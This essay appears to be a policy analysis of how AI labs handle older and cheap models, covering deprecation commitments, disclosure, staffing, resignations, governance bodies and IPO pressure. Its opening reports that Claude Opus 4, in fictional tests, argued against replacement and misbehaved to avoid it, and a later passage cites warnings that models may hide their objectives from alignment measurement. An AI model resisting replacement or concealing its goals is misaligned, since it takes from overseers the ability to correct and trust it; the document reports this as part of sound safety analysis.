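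In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of every model it had released, and of any model it later used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed, without committing to act on them. Anthropic made these promises partly for safety. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued against being replaced and, when it had no other option, had misbehaved to avoid it. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make such behaviour less likely. It also thinks models might have interests of their own.

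Preserving a model keeps future study possible but does not give anyone outside the company access to it. The notable exception so far is Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic retired in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced that paying users of its chat service could keep using the model and that developers could apply for access. Anthropic chose this model partly because users loved it and researchers found it interesting, and did not promise the same for other models. Eleven months after the retirement, Anthropic still listed making past models publicly available as something it hoped to do "at some point".

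A retired small model would probably be cheaper to keep available than Claude 3 Opus, because it needs fewer chips. Anthropic could offer one to approved researchers at limited speeds or for a few days each month. Researchers can keep their own copies of open-weight models, so they don't lose access when a developer retires one.

### What a lab would have to publish

Anthropic already publishes retirement dates, test results from each launch and some reports of incidents. To judge whether it or any other lab looks after its cheap models, outsiders would also need:

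- a dated record of changes to each model on sale and to its safeguards, with the reason for each change
- results from current safety tests on older models, since a system card from launch says little about faults that testers learned to look for later
- for each serious fault, which other models the lab checked, which ones had it, and when the lab corrected each
- the filters and monitoring that cover each model, including any that the lab reserves for its flagship
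- each model's approximate share of requests, and the number of incidents relative to its use
- the time between each incident and its discovery
- the terms on which outside researchers can use a model after retirement.

Suppose a lab finds the same fault in its flagship and its small model on 1 March. It corrects the flagship nine days later, on 10 March, but doesn't correct the small model until a new version comes out on 1 September, 184 days after finding the fault. If the small model handles 40% of the lab's requests, all of those requests go to a model with a known fault for six months, even if that model brings in only 1% of revenue.

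Labs may not want competitors to know how much customers use each model, and publishing details of a fault before fixing it can help attackers. Labs could publish usage in broad ranges and describe faults after fixing them, while giving independent evaluators the full figures immediately. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure in October but told TechCrunch that it underscored the need for independent verification.

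## Staff, priorities and who can overrule a commercial decision

Labs publish little about how they divide their staff and chips, so outsiders often learn about a change of priorities from employees, many of whom have left. The best-documented example is OpenAI's shift towards ChatGPT in late 2025.

### OpenAI puts ChatGPT first

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a licensed reprint of the article, cites ten current and former employees. Researchers have to ask senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that for several months, researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests refused or received too few credits to test their ideas. The teams behind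 Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected.

Competition seems to have driven the change. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests and Anthropic's Claude had become better at programming.

Only one of the three departures that the article links to the new strategy clearly concerned safety. Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research, left for Anthropic in January 2026. TechBriefly (2026) describes her work as safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Her work concerned the product OpenAI was putting first, and that product's success made her job harder, which is a different complaint from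 losing chips.

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led work on reasoning models, left the same month. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly disagreed with his scientific approach, so the refusal was at least partly a judgement about research. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested on leaving that OpenAI was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. He left in September 2025, three months before the "code red", so the "code red" cannot explain his departure.

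Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term research still took up most of the company's compute and investment and included hundreds of projects. Chen and the employees could both be right, because a company can use most of its compute for long-term research and still give particular projects too little. Neither side said how much compute or investment went to safety.

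The shift fits the expectation that when a lab narrows its focus, resources go to its main commercial work unless someone decides otherwise. It was not a move from cheap models to flagships, however, since both depend on language model research.

### Safety teams move into research

OpenAI also reorganised its safety staff in 2026. In February, it dissolved its mission alignment team, seven people whose job was to keep AGI development true to the company's mission of benefiting humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew (2026).

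In July, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the change. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen told staff that the merger would involve safety work earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. Chen also wrote in the memo that "we are training models at a much faster cadence", according to the newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. If releases come faster, safety staff need more influence or more people to examine each model as carefully as before.

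OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, left the same month without a replacement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. OpenAI said several research teams shared responsibility for ethics. Bakalar had made a similar point, telling a conference that no AI developer should rely on one person as its moral centre.

The months after the merger provide some evidence against the critics. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Heidecke's interim successor, Saachi Jain, publicly explained the cancellation. Evidently, a flagship could still be stopped with the safety team inside research. However, the public hears about cancelled launches but seldom about objections that fail.

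### Two public resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he accuses the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly and both were too focused on beating each other.

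The most prominent answer from inside Anthropic came from Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team and, speaking for himself, largely agreed with Coxon. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he considered the risk from current models low. In its share filing seven weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that people within the company worry about existential risk.

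David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI was more about products. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and argued in *The Atlantic* on 3 October that rushing from one launch to the next left the company too little room for care. He wanted frontier labs to be as rigorous about safety as nuclear plants. OpenAI usually releases a product, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

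If Robinson is right, a lab could make its work safer by launching less often. Dropping a cheap model would help only if the lab did not launch other models instead. Anthropic's record is discouraging because it released 11 versions of its larger models in the year without a new Haiku.

### What a resignation can show

A single resignation is weak evidence that a lab has cut its safety work, because people leave jobs for many reasons. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance of such a cut, or odds of 1 to 4. If senior safety researchers are twice as likely to quit after a cut, one resignation doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. A second resignation raises the chance to 50%, but only if the two people decided independently. If a rival hired them both for the same new project, the second resignation adds almost no evidence.

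Departing employees' statements can be more informative than their departures, especially if others can check them. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also complained about compute, and Fortune's unnamed sources supported that complaint. Coxon gave outsiders much less to check, and Fortune (2026) criticised him for offering no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring a warning.

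Coxon gave up money when he left Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. This makes it more likely that he meant what he said, but he could still be wrong about what the company is doing.

The larger problem is that outsiders rarely hear from the people who stay. If ten of a lab's 200 safety staff resign and all ten complain, the other 190 may agree with them, disagree, or think they can do more good by staying. Even a large exodus is hard to interpret. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the staff who worked on long-term AI risks had left within months, but he could not speak for all of their reasons.

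Staff who stay are more willing to speak publicly about the whole industry than about their employer's decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Confidential interviews, such as those behind the reports on ChatGPT and on staff fears about unreleased models, provide some of the missing information about individual companies' decisions.

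None of these cases isolates the effect of a product-line decision. OpenAI changed its priorities while its rivals were catching up, Coxon objected to a race between companies, and Robinson objected to the pace of launches. Better evidence would come from an anonymous survey of safety staff before and after a lab dropped a model, and a record of which requests for chips and people the lab refused. Comparing the results with those for other research staff would help distinguish a loss of safety resources from a general shortage.

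### Who can overrule the executives

An employee who thinks a commercial decision is dangerous needs someone with the power to reverse it. The main candidates for that role at Anthropic and OpenAI have quite different powers.

| Who | What they can see | What they can order | Do product-line decisions come before them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advance notice of some major steps, and whatever the company shares when seeking advice | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | Not routinely, as far as is known |
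| Anthropic's founders | What they learn from running the company | Election of the other three directors, and the result of most stockholder votes | Yes, as executives |
| Stockholders of a public benefit corporation | Mostly public filings | Nothing directly, but some can sue the directors | Only through a lawsuit |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The company's safety and security processes | Safety measures, up to halting a release | New models can, but prices and retirements probably do not |
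| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Documents and testimony that they demand | Penalties or changes, usually through a court or a settlement | Only if the lab may have broken the law |

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve renewable one-year terms. They can't order Anthropic to keep a model on sale or spend more on testing it. They would have to persuade the board, or replace directors until the board agreed.

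The trust is not told about every decision either. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from shortly before the listing, explains that Anthropic has to warn the trust before steps such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The post's examples do not include retiring a small model. The trustees would presumably learn of a retirement when customers did, which would give them about 60 days to object. But nobody has to announce a decision not to update a model.

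A vacancy can also leave the trust without a board majority. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was empty, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. If the board had split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have had the deciding vote. Directors do not have to side with whoever elected them, but an empty seat makes it easier for the executives to get their way.

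Mowshowitz reads the share filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support this. Lichtenberg (2026) lists four trustees in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be well placed to spot a conflict of interest, but they would need expert help to judge whether Haiku's safeguards were out of date.

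The duty to balance profit against the public benefit covers every decision, including those about products, but it is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over this duty if they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares. People harmed by a model cannot sue over it unless they own enough shares. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the outcome and make a choice that a person of sound judgement could approve. A decision to retire an unprofitable model would almost certainly meet this standard.

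The public benefit duty does more to protect directors who want to be cautious. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Twitter's directors, who had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. They could likewise defend keeping a cheap model that earned little but kept users under supervision.

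OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation. Under terms it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, who must put the mission ahead of stockholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. On paper, this gives the foundation more direct power over products than Anthropic's trust has. But the foundation had limited independence from the company when the new structure began, because every member of its board except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board.

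The committee's power to halt a release would not have given it a say in moving chips from experimental research to ChatGPT. It could have objected if the move weakened the safety processes it reviews, but only after noticing the effect.

Regulators can see internal records that outside researchers can't get. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act if a lab advertised safeguards it had quietly removed from an old model, but it has no general power to make a lab keep a model or set a safety budget. The Next Web reports that 42 state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and have demanded material on its advertising, user data and internal policies. That material could show how the company weighs safety against sales, but the investigators may not publish it.

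California's SB 53 also legally protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities, so they can raise an alarm without resigning. A neglected small model would rarely pose that much danger.

Suppose a lab stops updating its small model and moves the ten people who tested it to a commercial project. Because this involves no release, OpenAI's committee would have nothing to halt, and Anthropic's trustees might not hear about the decision. The FTC probably has no case unless the lab has misled its customers, and stockholders who gain from the savings are unlikely to sue. In practice, only the executives who made the decision, or staff who could persuade them to reverse it, could stop it. Outside powers work better against a dangerous release, where there is a definite event to block. In June, for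 example, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

### Whether a stock market listing adds pressure

Anthropic completed its share offering on 20 November 2026, at $83 a share, according to Anthropic (2026). OpenAI has also confidentially filed for a listing.

A listed company must report quarterly results to investors who can compare it with its rivals. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* warns that if OpenAI released a stronger model while Anthropic held back for safety reasons, analysts might call Anthropic too slow and investors could turn hostile. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the public benefit duty. A lower share price would hurt employees, who own shares, and could make it harder to raise money later. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the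 Associated Press that competition from Chinese open models might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to reconsider some of their safeguards.

The main reply is that unhappy shareholders can't vote Anthropic's leaders out. The seven founders jointly control one share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that it was meant to insulate the founders from outside pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. The founders' share lasts until the number of founders in the company that holds it has been below three for 90 days. But if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

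Founder control only helps safety if Anthropic's founders want to protect it. They make the commercial decisions, and each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this, which weakens their personal financial motive. But the founders believe Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to influence how AI develops, which could lead them to favour speed even without pressure from shareholders.

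Voting control also does not free the founders from the company's financial commitments. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale of shares, more than the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the 12 months after September. The listing may have reduced the pressure to sell products in the short term. But the commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and the money raised would cover about 13% of that. Anthropic has to find the rest from customers, lenders or new investors.

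Disclosure is the other possible restraint. Anthropic had to tell investors about its risks in its share filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warnings that Claude performs a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work. Anthropic also said that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at hiding their objectives. Investors who read these warnings have little ground to complain later that they weren't told safety might cost money.

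The figures that Anthropic has to publish are less useful for judging a product decision because they cover the whole company and don't list safety work or each model separately. Haiku brings in so little revenue that Anthropic could stop updating it, or halve the time spent testing it, without visibly changing its quarterly results.
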